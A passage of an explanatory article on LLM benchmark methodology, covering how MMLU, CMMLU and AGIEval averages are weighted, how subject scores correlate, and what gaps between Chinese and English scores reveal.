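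subject-weighted average = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_S) / S

For example, if a model gets 90 of 100 questions right in one subject and 150 of 300 in another, its question-weighted average is 240 / 400, or 60%. Its subject-weighted average is the mean of 90% and 50%, or 70%.

The gap between the two averages depends on whether the model does better or worse on long subjects:

question-weighted − subject-weighted = covariance of nᵢ and aᵢ / mean of nᵢ

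The covariance is the average, over all subjects, of (nᵢ − mean n) × (aᵢ − mean a). It is negative when a model tends to score lower on longer subjects. In the example, it is −2,000, and dividing by the mean length of 200 gives the gap of −10 points. If all subjects had the same length, the two averages would be equal.

MMLU's subjects range from 100 to 1,534 questions. Professional Law counts for 10.9% of the question-weighted average but 1.8% (one subject in 57) of the subject-weighted one. CMMLU's subjects range from 105 to 411 questions, so its two averages should usually be closer together.

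The papers average scores differently. Hendrycks and colleagues weight every MMLU question equally, which gives GPT-3 its score of 43.9%. Li and colleagues weight every CMMLU subject equally. Taking the mean of the four MMLU group scores instead gives GPT-3 44.2%. This counts each social science question about one and a half times as much as each humanities question, because the social sciences group is smaller.

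A gap of 0.3 points looks harmless, but the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A beats model B by 12 points on Professional Law and on Moral Scenarios, and B beats A by 2 points on each of the other 55 MMLU subjects. The two long subjects have 2,429 questions and the rest have 11,613. A's overall lead is then:

- weighted by question: (12 × 2,429 − 2 × 11,613) / 14,042 = +0.4 points
- weighted by subject: (12 × 2 − 2 × 55) / 57 = −1.5 points

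With exactly the same answers, A wins if every question counts equally and B wins if every subject does. To draw level, A needs a lead of 9.6 points on the two long subjects when weighting by question, but 55 points when weighting by subject. The humanities score is even more sensitive to the weighting. A is behind on 11 of the 13 humanities subjects, yet it leads by 5.2 points weighted by question and by 0.2 weighted by subject. A claim that A is "much stronger in the humanities" would therefore depend on two subjects and on weighting by question.

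The same pattern would not change the winner on CMMLU. Its two longest subjects, Jurisprudence and Professional Medicine, have 787 questions in total. If A led by 12 points on those two and trailed by 2 on each of the other 65, B would win by 1.0 points in an average weighted by question and by 1.6 in one weighted by subject.

### Which average a published MMLU score uses

Evaluation programs and developers don't all average scores the same way. EleutherAI's documentation, lm-evaluation-harness' *Groups and Benchmarks*, describes MMLU as question-weighted and explains how to switch to the subject-weighted average. The UK government's collection of tests also uses simple accuracy over all questions, according to Inspect Evals' *MMLU*. For the Llama 3.1 models, Meta's *eval details* gives subject-weighted averages unless it states otherwise, and lists the question-weighted ones separately.

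Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard also gave each subject equal weight in 2023. ykoreeda (2023), in *MMLU reproducibility issue*, reported that averaging the subject scores did not reproduce the leaderboard's number. A maintainer replied that the displayed score was the average of all the subject scores, and the discussion closed without an explanation of the mismatch.

The most useful format comes from EvalScope, an evaluation program whose results table has a column for each of the four groups, one for the question-weighted average and one for the plain average. The number of questions is also worth checking. EvalScope's table lists a total of 13,985, which is 57 fewer than the usual 14,042, a difference of exactly one question per subject. The most likely cause is that the code skipped the first line of each subject's file, perhaps by mistaking it for a header.

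Neither average is the correct one. Weighting by question treats MMLU as one long exam, but the length of a subject depends mainly on how many free questions the students found. As a result, bar exam questions count 15 times as much as US foreign policy, though nobody decided they should. Weighting by subject avoids this, but the result then depends on how the compilers happened to divide up each field. Mathematics and statistics, which form five MMLU subjects, count for 8.8% of the total when weighted by subject and 7.6% when weighted by question. Law, which forms three, counts for 5.3% and 12.6%.

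When comparing models, using the same average for all of them matters more than which average it is. Where subject scores are available, calculating both averages takes a few minutes. If they rank two models differently, the ranking depends on the weighting and doesn't support a general claim that either model is better. This is a practical concern among the top models, since Hy4 Base and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base were only half a point apart on MMLU in Tencent's 2026 tests.

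### MMLU scores from only five subjects

Some published "MMLU" scores leave out most of the test. Stanford's HELM Lite ranking uses only five subjects: Abstract Algebra, College Chemistry, Computer Security, Econometrics and US Foreign Policy (Mai and Liang, *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*). An earlier ranking, HELM Classic, also used five.

Those five subjects have 514 test questions, less than 4% of the total. The paper classes three as STEM and two as social sciences, so the score leaves out the humanities and "other" subjects, including law, history, medicine and business. The five do vary widely in difficulty, and include both GPT-3's best subject in 2020 (US Foreign Policy, 69%) and its worst (College Chemistry, 26%). But with so few subjects, each one has a large influence on the result.

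In one experiment, Alzahrani and colleagues used only College Chemistry, College Mathematics and Global Facts, after editing questions whose options referred to each other. Yi-34B, an open model from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored about 50% on these three subjects and 73% on all 57, both times without solved examples. HELM uses different subjects, so the size of this gap does not apply to its selection, but a score from a handful of subjects clearly can't replace the full average.

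Mai and Liang later added a separate ranking, HELM MMLU, that uses all 57 subjects. They warn that its scores often differ from those in HELM Lite for this reason. Someone who finds two different HELM scores for the same model should therefore first check which ranking each came from.

### AGIEval's average has 21 rows for 20 tasks

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that GPT-4 averaged 56.4% on AGIEval without solved examples. This task-weighted average is flawed because it includes a row that isn't one of the benchmark's 20 tasks. The results table has 21 rows because it lists the SAT English task twice, once in the normal form and once with the reading passages removed to check how many questions a model can answer without them.

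GPT-4's 21 scores add up to 1,184.0, and dividing by 21 gives the published 56.4%. Without the extra row, on which it scored 51.0%, the total is 1,133.0 and the average over the 20 real tasks is 56.65%. The error is small here because 51.0% is close to the average.

The extra row for questions without passages affects the average more when GPT-4 writes out its reasoning first, because its score on those questions then falls to 25.2%. With that row included, written reasoning raised GPT-4's published average from 56.4% to 58.4%, a gain of 2.0 points. Over the 20 real tasks, the average rises from 56.65% to 60.0%, a gain of 3.4 points. Including the extra row therefore reduces the measured gain by about two fifths.

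Weighting by question changes the average far more. Weighting GPT-4's accuracy on each of the 20 tasks by the task's share of the 8,062 questions gives about 51.2%, more than 5 points below the published average. Most of the drop comes from three tasks, the two on Chinese law and the MATH competition problems. They have 1,000 questions each and make up 37% of AGIEval's questions but only 15% of its tasks. GPT-4 scored between 31% and 36% on them.

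The change affects some comparisons more than others. GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT is 13.5 points with either method, because ChatGPT was also weak on the long tasks. But the gap between GPT-4 and the average human test-taker grows from 10.7 points to 14.5. The human average falls by little more than a point, because people did comparatively well on some of the questions where GPT-4 scored lowest.

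## Do different subject scores measure different abilities?

A developer may care more about how a model's scores differ between subjects than about its average. Hendrycks and colleagues called MMLU "ideal for identifying a model's blind spots" because it covers so many subjects in detail. But a low score alone doesn't reveal a blind spot. GPT-3 scored lowest in College Chemistry, which could be because it was unusually bad at chemistry or because the questions are hard for every model. And if models that do well in one subject always do equally well in the others, 57 scores give little more information than one.

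### Calculation and recall

Nine of GPT-3's ten weakest subjects in 2020 were STEM subjects that depend on mathematics or calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 picked up declarative knowledge (facts it can state) more readily than procedural knowledge (methods it can carry out). For example, GPT-3 could spell out PEMDAS, the acronym for the order of operations in arithmetic, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. It also did badly on Professional Law and Moral Scenarios, which don't depend on calculation.

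Li and colleagues similarly argued that STEM scores on CMMLU are low because STEM questions usually need complex reasoning, while humanities and social science questions mostly test recall of facts. Baichuan2-13B, for instance, scored 67.4% on humanities and 48.4% on STEM. Their closest test of this explanation was to ask six models to reason step by step before answering. On STEM, ChatGPT improved only from 45.2% to 46.6%, and four of the six models got worse. Part of the drop came from answers that the search patterns missed, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

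Later models show a different pattern on MMLU:

| Model | Humanities | Social sciences | STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 40.8 | 50.4 | 36.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with chain of thought | 62.4 | 76.7 | 66.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.8 | 73.2 | 77.0 |
| 2026 test, model A | 62.5 | 78.7 | 83.0 |
| 2026 test, model B | 71.6 | 88.3 | 91.3 |
| 2026 test, model C | 77.1 | 88.3 | 90.6 |
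| 2026 test, model D | 83.5 | 92.3 | 94.4 |

*TORSO* (2025), a paper on prompting methods, is the source of the two Llama rows. The R1 version is a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on written reasoning from its R1 model. The two models score almost the same on MMLU overall, at 69.5% and 69.4%, but the R1 version scores 10 points higher on STEM and 2 to 5 points lower on each of the remaining groups, including "other".

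Asking a model for written reasoning had a different effect from training it on written reasoning. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, chain of thought raised scores over the paper's baseline prompt by 12 points in STEM, 11 in humanities and 13 in social sciences. If models failed STEM questions mainly because they had no room to work them out, STEM should have gained the most. The results fit better with the idea that training teaches a model procedures it can then apply, though the evidence comes from very few models.

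The last four rows come from *Thinking Inertia* (2026), which studies what happens when users instruct models to answer without thinking first. All four models scored highest on STEM. They also ignored the instruction most often on STEM questions, so their high scores there may still depend on written reasoning. Leaked questions may also have raised these scores, since *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found the most signs of contamination in STEM. The humanities, which consist largely of law and moral scenarios, are now the weakest of the three groups.

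Results on other tests are mixed. *UrduMMLU* (2026), a benchmark in Urdu, reports that the strongest models are close to saturation in several STEM subjects and do worse on humanities subjects that centre on Urdu. Mathematics, physics and chemistry are still the weakest subjects in *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses open-ended rather than multiple-choice questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. The average mark across 21 models was 7.29 out of 10 in mathematics and 8.52 in philosophy, and the models differed most in mathematical reasoning. STEM is therefore no longer the weak group for strong models on MMLU, but it can still be for weaker models or on other kinds of exam.

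### Models that do well in one subject usually do well in others

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, used an archived version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard to analyse the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 MMLU questions. They left out the Miscellaneous subject, whose questions have too little in common, and compared the other 56 subjects in pairs.

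For each pair, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores, where 1 means that the two scores rise together along a straight line and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916. For the median pair, one score accounts for 84% of the variation in the other (the square of the correlation). In this collection of models, a model's score in one subject therefore usually gives a good idea of how it ranks in another.

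Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, asked how few subjects a developer would need to run. He used 5,452 models from the same leaderboard, so his results are not independent of those of Xie and colleagues. The best single subject predicted the other 56 with an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Five well-chosen subjects raised this to 0.92. Two of the five, Professional Psychology and Miscellaneous, were the best predictors for 48 of the other subjects. The remaining three were all in mathematics, and two of them, College Mathematics and Abstract Algebra, were chosen because the earlier picks predicted them worst.

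These correlations come mostly from related models. In the data of Xie and colleagues, about 2% of the models came from the official accounts of major developers, and the other 98% were community variants, such as fine-tuned or merged versions of a small number of original models. Variants of one model tend to share its strengths and weaknesses, so a thousand of them provide much less evidence about how abilities are related than a thousand separately trained models would.

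The wide range of model sizes also raises all the correlations, because larger models tend to do better in every subject. The models had from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters (weights), with a median of 7 billion. Among a few leading models with similar total scores, the correlations could be much lower.

In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) tested 29 models, including newer ones such as versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, on 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder benchmark written by subject experts. They then simulated 29 models that each had a single ability, to see how much subjects would appear to differ by chance alone.

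A question's subject explained 3.5% of the main patterns in the answers, close to the 3.1% in simulations of models with one ability. However, the models' rankings differed more between subjects than in the simulations, with a median correlation of 0.43 compared with 0.68. Sharma and colleagues calculate that their best test would usually have detected separate abilities with a correlation of 0.8 or less, but not abilities with a correlation of 0.9. Clearly separate abilities are therefore unlikely, but the data don't rule out smaller differences.

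### Separating ability from difficulty

Raw scores mix up how good a model is with how hard the questions are. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the two separately. Xie and colleagues used a standard version, in which the probability of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × θ + d)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability in the subject, scaled so that the mean across models is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The number d describes how easy the question is. The number a, called discrimination, describes how strongly the chance of a correct answer depends on ability.

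Suppose a question has a = 1.5 and d = −0.5. For a model one standard deviation above average, a × θ + d is 1, so its chance of answering correctly is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. An average model has a 38% chance, and a model one standard deviation below average has a 12% chance. With the same d but a = 0.2, the chances are 43%, 38% and 33%, so the question hardly separates strong models from weak ones. The formula has no minimum chance for guessing, which is a weakness for four-option questions because a random guess is right 25% of the time.

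Xie and colleagues estimated *a* for each question. For 2,589 questions (19.6%), *a* was zero, meaning that a right answer gives no information about ability. On average, models answered only 17.1% of these questions correctly, less than they would by guessing, and better models tended to do slightly worse on them. Wrong answer keys or very tempting wrong options could cause this. The method doesn't allow *a* to be negative, so it sets *a* to zero for such questions.

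They also estimated a general ability for each model, as well as a separate ability in every subject. The table below shows how closely the ranking of models in some subjects matches the ranking by general ability, where 1 means the same order:

| Subject | Rank correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Professional Psychology | 1.000 |
| Professional Law | 0.993 |
| US Foreign Policy | 0.985 |
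| High School Physics | 0.906 |
| Moral Scenarios | 0.901 |
| High School Mathematics | 0.886 |
| Abstract Algebra | 0.847 |
| Global Facts | 0.697 |
| College Mathematics | 0.442 |

The figures near 1 are partly a product of the method, which moves each subject's estimated ability towards the general one unless the answers give good evidence of a difference. It can therefore make the two rankings identical when the real ones differ slightly. The low figures are more informative because they are low despite this effect. Most are in mathematics and physics, which suggests that quantitative skill varies somewhat independently of general knowledge.

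Guessing is probably part of the reason College Mathematics has a low figure, since the subject is short and many models do badly on it. But short subjects don't always have low figures. US Foreign Policy has 99 questions in this dataset and a figure of 0.985, while Moral Scenarios has 895 questions and a figure of 0.901.

When Xie and colleagues assumed that every subject measures the same ability, 271 models fell more than 1,000 places in the ranking. These models had done particularly well in subjects such as Moral Scenarios, Professional Law and Elementary Mathematics. A single ability therefore describes most models well but some badly. For an overall ranking, the plain average of subject scores often works as well as the estimated general ability, since the two methods shared 19 of their top 20 models.

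### Do the benchmarks rank models alike?

If one general ability mostly determines scores, models should rank similarly on different exam benchmarks. Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?*, compared the rankings of 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The rank correlation was above 0.7 for every pair among AGIEval, CMMLU, C-Eval, MMLU and ARC (a set of school science questions). Within MMLU, CMMLU and C-Eval, the rankings by subject group were also very close to the overall ranking. They concluded that testing a model on one benchmark from this set is enough.

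That conclusion is too strong. If scores follow a normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.7 means that about a quarter of model pairs rank in the opposite order on the two benchmarks. This is most likely for models with similar scores, which are the ones people most want to compare. In Baidu's 2026 tests, for example, ERNIE 5.0-Base beat Kimi K2-Base on MMLU and AGIEval but lost to it on CMMLU. Zan and colleagues also had too few models above 20 billion parameters to get stable results for them.

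Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Data Attributes Insufficiency of Evaluation Benchmarks for LLMs*, looked at whether the order of models depends on which questions a benchmark includes. They ranked 40 models on MMLU, CMMLU and M3KE, separately for humanities, social sciences and STEM. They then sorted the questions into topics, drew a sample from each topic and ranked the models again. Next, they asked GPT-4 whether pairs of questions on a topic tested the same concept, and removed the redundant ones. In a separate analysis, they used only hard questions, which few of 20 other models had answered correctly. The table gives the range of rank correlations with the original order across the three groups:

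| Questions used | M3KE | CMMLU | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from each topic | 0.991–0.996 | 0.987–0.996 | 0.991–0.997 |
| Sample without redundant questions | 0.989–0.996 | 0.985–0.996 | 0.989–0.995 |
| Hard questions only | 0.669–0.721 | 0.658–0.698 | 0.409–0.447 |

Liu and colleagues concluded that redundancy is the quality benchmark builders most often overlook. In their own results, removing redundant questions changed the correlations by at most 0.004, which suggests that redundancy does little harm to rankings. Redundant questions mainly waste computing time. The correlations are high partly because the sampled questions come from the original test, so the rankings being compared share some answers.

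The order changes much more when only hard questions count. This could mean that hard questions need a different ability, but scores on them are also low, so luck plays a larger part. Hard questions are also more likely to have errors, and the questions that Xie and colleagues found uninformative were mostly very hard ones. Still, only questions that weaker models get wrong can separate models near the top of the scale, so high agreement over the whole test may not extend to the leading models.

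### When a subject score adds information

Exam boards face the same problem when they report a candidate's marks by topic. These marks, called subscores, are useful only if they add information that the total doesn't give. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed comparing how well the subscore and the total each predict the candidate's true score in the topic. The true score is the average the candidate would get over many similar sets of questions. If the total predicts it with less error, the subscore isn't worth reporting on its own.

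Sinharay (2019), in *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing*, states that a subscore adds value if its reliability is larger than the total score's proportional reduction in mean squared error. Reliability is the share of the differences between candidates that comes from true differences rather than luck. The proportional reduction in mean squared error is the share of the error in predicting true topic scores that disappears when one uses the total instead of giving everyone the average.

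MMLU has so many questions that luck barely affects the total. The reduction in error is then close to r², where r is the correlation between the total and the true subject scores. For MMLU, the rule becomes:

a subject score adds value if reliability > r²

On a subject with 100 questions where models average 60%, luck alone gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, as they might on a leaderboard with many small and large models, the reliability is 15² / (15² + 4.9²), or 0.90. The subject score then adds value only if r² is below 0.90, so r must be below 0.95.

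Many subjects probably fail this test. If r is 0.97, r² is 0.94, so the total predicts a model's true score in the subject better than 100 questions on the subject do. College Mathematics passes easily. Figures from Xie and colleagues imply an r of about 0.66 between College Mathematics ability and general ability, so r² is only 0.44.

Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a shortcut based on simulated exams:

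value-added ratio = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × r

In their version, r is the correlation with the rest of the test after correction for luck, and a ratio above 1 means that the subscore adds value. The shortcut gives ratios of 0.96 for the subject with r = 0.97 and 1.17 for College Mathematics, so it leads to the same decisions. They also applied both methods to two real exams for health professionals. By Haberman's test, only 4 of the 12 subscores were better than the total.

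Scores for groups of subjects are more reliable than single-subject scores because each group has thousands of questions. MMLU's STEM score has a reliability above 0.99 under the same assumptions, so luck has almost no effect on it. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) estimated a correlation of 0.965 between STEM and non-STEM ability across 1,000 models. Since the total score includes STEM, that makes r² between the total and STEM ability about 0.96. The STEM score's reliability is higher than this, so it adds some information to the total. A developer who picks the top 50 models by total score misses 22% of the models they would have chosen for STEM.

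The result also depends on which models are compared. If models have the same total score, the total can't explain any difference in their subject scores, so even a short subject can add information. But on 100 questions, luck can easily produce a difference of several points.

### Looking for a real gap

A model with strong general ability can still have real gaps in single subjects. The median correlation between two subjects' scores in the data of Xie and colleagues is 0.916, which leaves 16% of the variation in one subject unexplained by the other. The standard deviation of the unexplained part is √0.16, or 40%, of the subject's original standard deviation. If the original is 15 points, models typically score about 6 points above or below the prediction from the other subject, partly by chance.

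Some departures are too large or too systematic to be due to chance. The two Llama models with nearly the same total differ by 10 points on more than 3,000 STEM questions, where chance would rarely produce a gap of even 3 points. On CMMLU, Baichuan2-13B trailed GPT-4 by 9 points overall but beat it in 8 subjects. Six of these were China-specific, and the other two, Arts and Philosophy, have a strong Chinese element.

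To find such gaps, a developer can compare each subject score with the score that the model's total predicts:

1. Collect total and subject scores for many other models, all from the same evaluation code.
2. For each subject, fit a straight line that predicts the subject score from the total.
3. Subtract the predicted score from the model's actual score.
4. Compare the difference with how far the other models usually fall from the line.

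For example, suppose that models with a total of 70% average 48% on College Mathematics, and that each extra point in the total goes with 1.2 extra points on the subject. A model with a total of 75% should then score about 54%. If it scores 40%, it is 14 points below the prediction. If the other models' scores have a standard deviation of 6 points around their predicted scores, this model is 2.3 standard deviations below its prediction, which is a possible blind spot. A score of 50% would be low, but ordinary for a model with that total.

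With 57 subjects, about three will fall more than two standard deviations from the line by chance. A single large difference is therefore a reason to test further, for instance with new questions on the same topic or with related subjects such as High School Mathematics and Abstract Algebra. If the gap appears there too, it is much less likely to be due to chance.

The choice of comparison models also matters. Smola found that predictions for a family of related models usually got worse when he left the whole family out of the data. A new model can therefore fall far from the line because its developer trained it differently from the others, even if it isn't unusually weak in any one subject. The gap is still useful information about the model as a whole.

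When there is no room to list every subject, *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) proposes reporting Harmony, a measure of how evenly a model's performance is spread over the parts of a benchmark, next to the average. Harmony can show that an average hides large differences, but readers still need the subject scores to find out where those differences are.

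## What does a gap between Chinese and English scores show?

In Tencent's 2026 tests, all three base models scored much higher on AGIEval's Chinese tasks than on its English ones. The gap was 15.2 points for Hy4 flash Base, 11.9 for Hy4 Base and 11.6 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base. Better Chinese is probably not the main reason, because it should also have put their CMMLU scores well above their MMLU scores. The two Hy4 models scored only 2.9 and 1.5 points higher on CMMLU than on MMLU, and the DeepSeek model scored 0.4 points lower.

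A gap between a Chinese score and an English score can have four causes:

- Command of the language: how well the model understands the question and its options in Chinese or English.
- Local knowledge: laws, history and customs that matter mainly in one country.
- Difficulty: one exam may simply be harder than the other.
- Make-up: the tests may contain different shares of mathematics, law and so on, or different question formats.

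A comparison can isolate one of these causes only if the other three stay the same. Common comparisons rarely manage this:

| Comparison | Language | Local knowledge | Difficulty | Make-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval's Chinese and English tasks | differs | differs | differs | differs |
| CMMLU and MMLU | differs | differs | differs | differs |
| CMMLU's China-specific subjects and its other subjects | same | differs | differs | differs |
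| MMLU in Chinese translation and a test from China | same | differs | differs | differs |
| The same questions in both languages | differs | same | same, if the translation is good | same |

### AGIEval's Chinese and English sides

AGIEval's 12 Chinese tasks (4,731 questions) and 8 English ones (3,331) have little content in common:

| Content | Chinese side | English side |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese law | 2,000 (42%) | none |
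| Mathematics | 469 (10%) | 1,474 (44%) |
| Civil service logic questions (LogiQA) | 651 (14%) | 651 (20%) |
| LSAT reasoning and reading | none | 1,000 (30%) |
| Biology, chemistry and physics | 617 (13%) | none |
| Language exams | 552 (12%) | 206 (6%) |
| History and geography | 442 (9%) | none |

Without solved examples, GPT-4 averaged 60.1% on the English tasks and 54.4% on the Chinese ones in 2023, a gap of 5.7 points. Weighting by question instead of by task lowers both averages but leaves the gap almost unchanged, at 5.9 points.

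The choice of tasks matters much more. One of the 12 Chinese tasks is the Gaokao English paper, whose 306 questions test Chinese pupils' English. Zhong and colleagues count it as Chinese because it belongs to a Chinese exam. It is also GPT-4's best task, at 91.9%. Moving it to the English tasks raises the English average to 63.6% and lowers the Chinese average to 50.9%, which more than doubles the gap, to 12.7 points.

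Leaving out the two Chinese law tasks, on which GPT-4 did badly, narrows the gap. With the Gaokao English paper back in its original place, the Chinese average is then 58.8% and the gap is only 1.3 points. All of these calculations use the same GPT-4 answers.

AGIEval's human scores are too unreliable to show whether its English or Chinese tasks are harder, so they can't be used to correct for difficulty. The "average" human scores have a mean of 63.9% on the English tasks and 69.3% on the Chinese ones, which puts GPT-4 3.8 points behind people in English and 14.9 behind in Chinese. But the human scores come from groups that can't be compared, and the English mean uses one student's 40% as the MATH score. Replacing that score with the mean of all six students, 72%, raises GPT-4's English deficit to 7.8 points.

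Asking GPT-4 to write out its reasoning before answering widened the gap to 16.6 points, with 70.0% in English and 53.4% in Chinese. Nearly all of the English gain came from three mathematics tasks. On one of them, SAT mathematics, GPT-4 rose from 64.6% to 95.0%. The Chinese tasks include less mathematics, and GPT-4 barely improved on those tasks overall.

Zhong and colleagues concluded that chain of thought works differently in different languages, citing mathematics, where it raised scores on the English tests and lowered them on the Gaokao. That was true of ChatGPT, but chain of thought raised GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice Gaokao mathematics questions from 47.0% to 50.7%. The English and Chinese questions also come from different exams, so comparing the scores can't separate the effect of language from the effect of the questions.

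### The LogiQA questions in both languages

LogiQA is the only set of questions that AGIEval includes in both Chinese and English, so it gives the closest comparison of the two languages. The Chinese version is the original. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 58.8% on the Chinese version and 49.3% on the English one, although its overall average on AGIEval was higher in English.

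Zhong and colleagues also tested other models and prompts. In each cell below, the English score comes first and the Chinese score second:

| Model | No examples | No examples, chain of thought | Solved examples | Solved examples, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49.3 / 58.8 | 57.8 / 57.5 | 63.9 / 65.0 | 62.7 / 61.9 |
| ChatGPT | 35.0 / 41.0 | 39.9 / 38.9 | 43.5 / 46.2 | 38.9 / 38.6 |
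| Text-Davinci-003 | 22.7 / 40.3 | 36.9 / 36.7 | 43.5 / 43.2 | 37.5 / 40.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 18.4 / 23.5 | 30.3 / 27.1 | not tested | not tested |

Chain-of-thought prompting removed the gap between GPT-4's Chinese and English scores. Its English score rose by 8.5 points, and its Chinese score fell by 1.3 points, or about eight questions. But solved examples nearly removed the gap too, without any written reasoning. GPT-4 therefore scored much higher in Chinese than in English with only one of the four prompts.

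Every model did better in Chinese with that prompt, including Vicuna-13B, which is based on Meta's mainly English LLaMA, so a better command of Chinese is unlikely to be the cause. Guessing would be expected to score 25%. In English, Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, scored slightly below that, at 22.7%, and Vicuna scored well below it. Solved examples raised Text-Davinci-003's English score by 20.8 points but its Chinese score by only 2.9. Since solved examples mostly show a model the expected format, some of the English deficit probably came from how the models responded to the English prompt, or from answers the code could not read.

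Translation may explain part of the rest. A translated logic puzzle can lose a small distinction that the answer depends on, or become awkward to read. On *P-MMEval* (2024), a set of parallel tests in several languages, models scored highest in English on tests originally written in English and highest in Chinese on tests originally written in Chinese. The paper suggests that translation may make questions harder in languages far from the original. The English LogiQA questions, all translated from Chinese, may therefore understate a model's ability in English. A fairer test would use questions translated in both directions.

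### What CMMLU's China-specific score shows

CMMLU has no English version, so it can't measure a gap between the languages. Li and colleagues used its 15 subjects labelled China-specific to look for differences between Chinese and multilingual models. They compared GPT-4 with the chat version of Baichuan2-13B subject by subject, without giving either model solved examples. According to their text, the Chinese model scored higher in 8 subjects, 6 of them China-specific.

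The paper's table of subject scores gives a different count from its text. Without solved examples, Baichuan2-13B led in 10 subjects. Six are China-specific, but the others are Arts, Education, Legal and Moral Basis, and Public Relations. GPT-4 was slightly ahead in Philosophy, which the text counts as a win for Baichuan2-13B. With five solved examples, Baichuan2-13B led in only 6 subjects, 3 of them China-specific.

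Some of these leads are tiny. Baichuan2-13B was ahead by one question out of 174 (0.6 points) in Public Relations and by two questions in Chinese Teacher Qualification. Its leads in Chinese Literature (7.9 points without examples in the prompt and 9.9 with them) and Arts (8.7 and 5.6) are better evidence of a real difference, because they are larger and appear with both prompts. GPT-4 still led in most of the China-specific subjects, including Chinese Driving Rule, Chinese Food Culture and Traditional Chinese Medicine.

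Comparing two models on two related subjects gives a better idea of local knowledge. CMMLU has separate subjects for Chinese History and World History, both in Chinese:

| Model and prompt | Chinese History | World History | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 76.5 | 84.5 | −8.0 |
| Baichuan2-13B, no examples | 72.8 | 64.6 | +8.2 |
| GPT-4, five examples | 77.7 | 83.9 | −6.2 |
| Baichuan2-13B, five examples | 69.7 | 68.9 | +0.8 |

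Chinese History and World History may differ in difficulty, but both models answered the same questions, so comparing their score gaps between the two subjects removes most of that effect. Baichuan2-13B's Chinese History score minus its World History score was 16.2 points higher than the same difference for GPT-4 without examples in the prompt, and 7.0 points higher with them. Both results suggest that Baichuan2-13B knew relatively more about China, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the prompt.

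The China-specific average also mixes several kinds of knowledge. Elementary Chinese, Modern Chinese and Ancient Chinese test the language itself. Construction Project Management tests professional rules. One sample question is about which of Confucius's disciples was good at business (Zi Gong), a fact about China that is the same in any language. A model could raise its China-specific score by improving at any of these.

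A low score doesn't necessarily mean a lack of local knowledge either. Both models scored only about 40% on Ancient Chinese, so it was very hard even for the Chinese-oriented model.

Some CMMLU answers are correct only in mainland China. Cars drive on the right there, for example, but on the left in Hong Kong. The subject line in the prompt names the country for Chinese Driving Rule, but not for Jurisprudence, Professional Law or College Law. Those three subjects include constitutional, criminal and marriage law, and their answers presumably follow Chinese law. A model has to infer from the language which country's law applies, and it gets no credit for an answer that is right only under Taiwan's law.

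Those law subjects are not among the 15 labelled China-specific. Li and colleagues say they left out subjects such as Arts and Philosophy because these mix Chinese and global content. The China-specific average therefore misses much local knowledge, some of which is counted in the average of the remaining subjects. Comparing the two averages probably understates how much local content affects scores.

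### MMLU's American and Western content

MMLU has local content too, but no label for it. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, set out to measure how much. They took 50 random questions from each of the 57 subjects, 2,850 in all, and asked 200 annotators to review the English text. At least three annotators looked at each question and marked whether answering it required one of the following:

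- knowledge of a particular culture
- knowledge of a particular region
- knowledge of a dialect, such as local slang

A question received a mark if at least half of its annotators chose that mark. Singh and colleagues call questions with any of these marks culturally sensitive and the rest culturally agnostic.

The annotators classed 792 questions (28%) as culturally sensitive. Among those with a single culture tag, 86.5% were tagged Western, and about three quarters of the Western questions required knowledge of the United States. Among those with a single region tag, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Only 3.1% of the culture tags were for East Asia.

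The share varies a great deal between subject groups:

| Group | Questions reviewed | Culturally sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 650 | 442 (68%) |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 (35%) |
| STEM | 950 | 23 (2%) |
| Medical | 350 | 19 (5%) |
| Business | 200 | 36 (18%) |
| Other | 100 | 64 (64%) |

(The paper's text gives 30 for STEM, but the groups add up to 792 only with 23.)

The 28% figure weights every subject equally, because the sample has 50 questions from each. The full test has more questions from the humanities than from any other subject group, so if the shares in the table hold there, about 36% of MMLU's questions are culturally sensitive. An MMLU score averaged over questions therefore depends more on American and Western knowledge than one averaged over subjects.

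The label is broad. Annotators put it on more than 80% of the Philosophy questions, for example, but a question about what Kant argued has the same answer in China and the United States. CMMLU's China-specific label is narrower, so comparing the 28% for MMLU with the 22% of CMMLU questions in China-specific subjects doesn't show which benchmark depends more on local knowledge.

Every sampled question in Moral Scenarios counted as culturally sensitive because the instructions refer to moral standards in the US, but annotators disagreed about this subject more than any other. The subject has so many questions that it noticeably affects the estimate for the full test.

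### What changes when MMLU is translated

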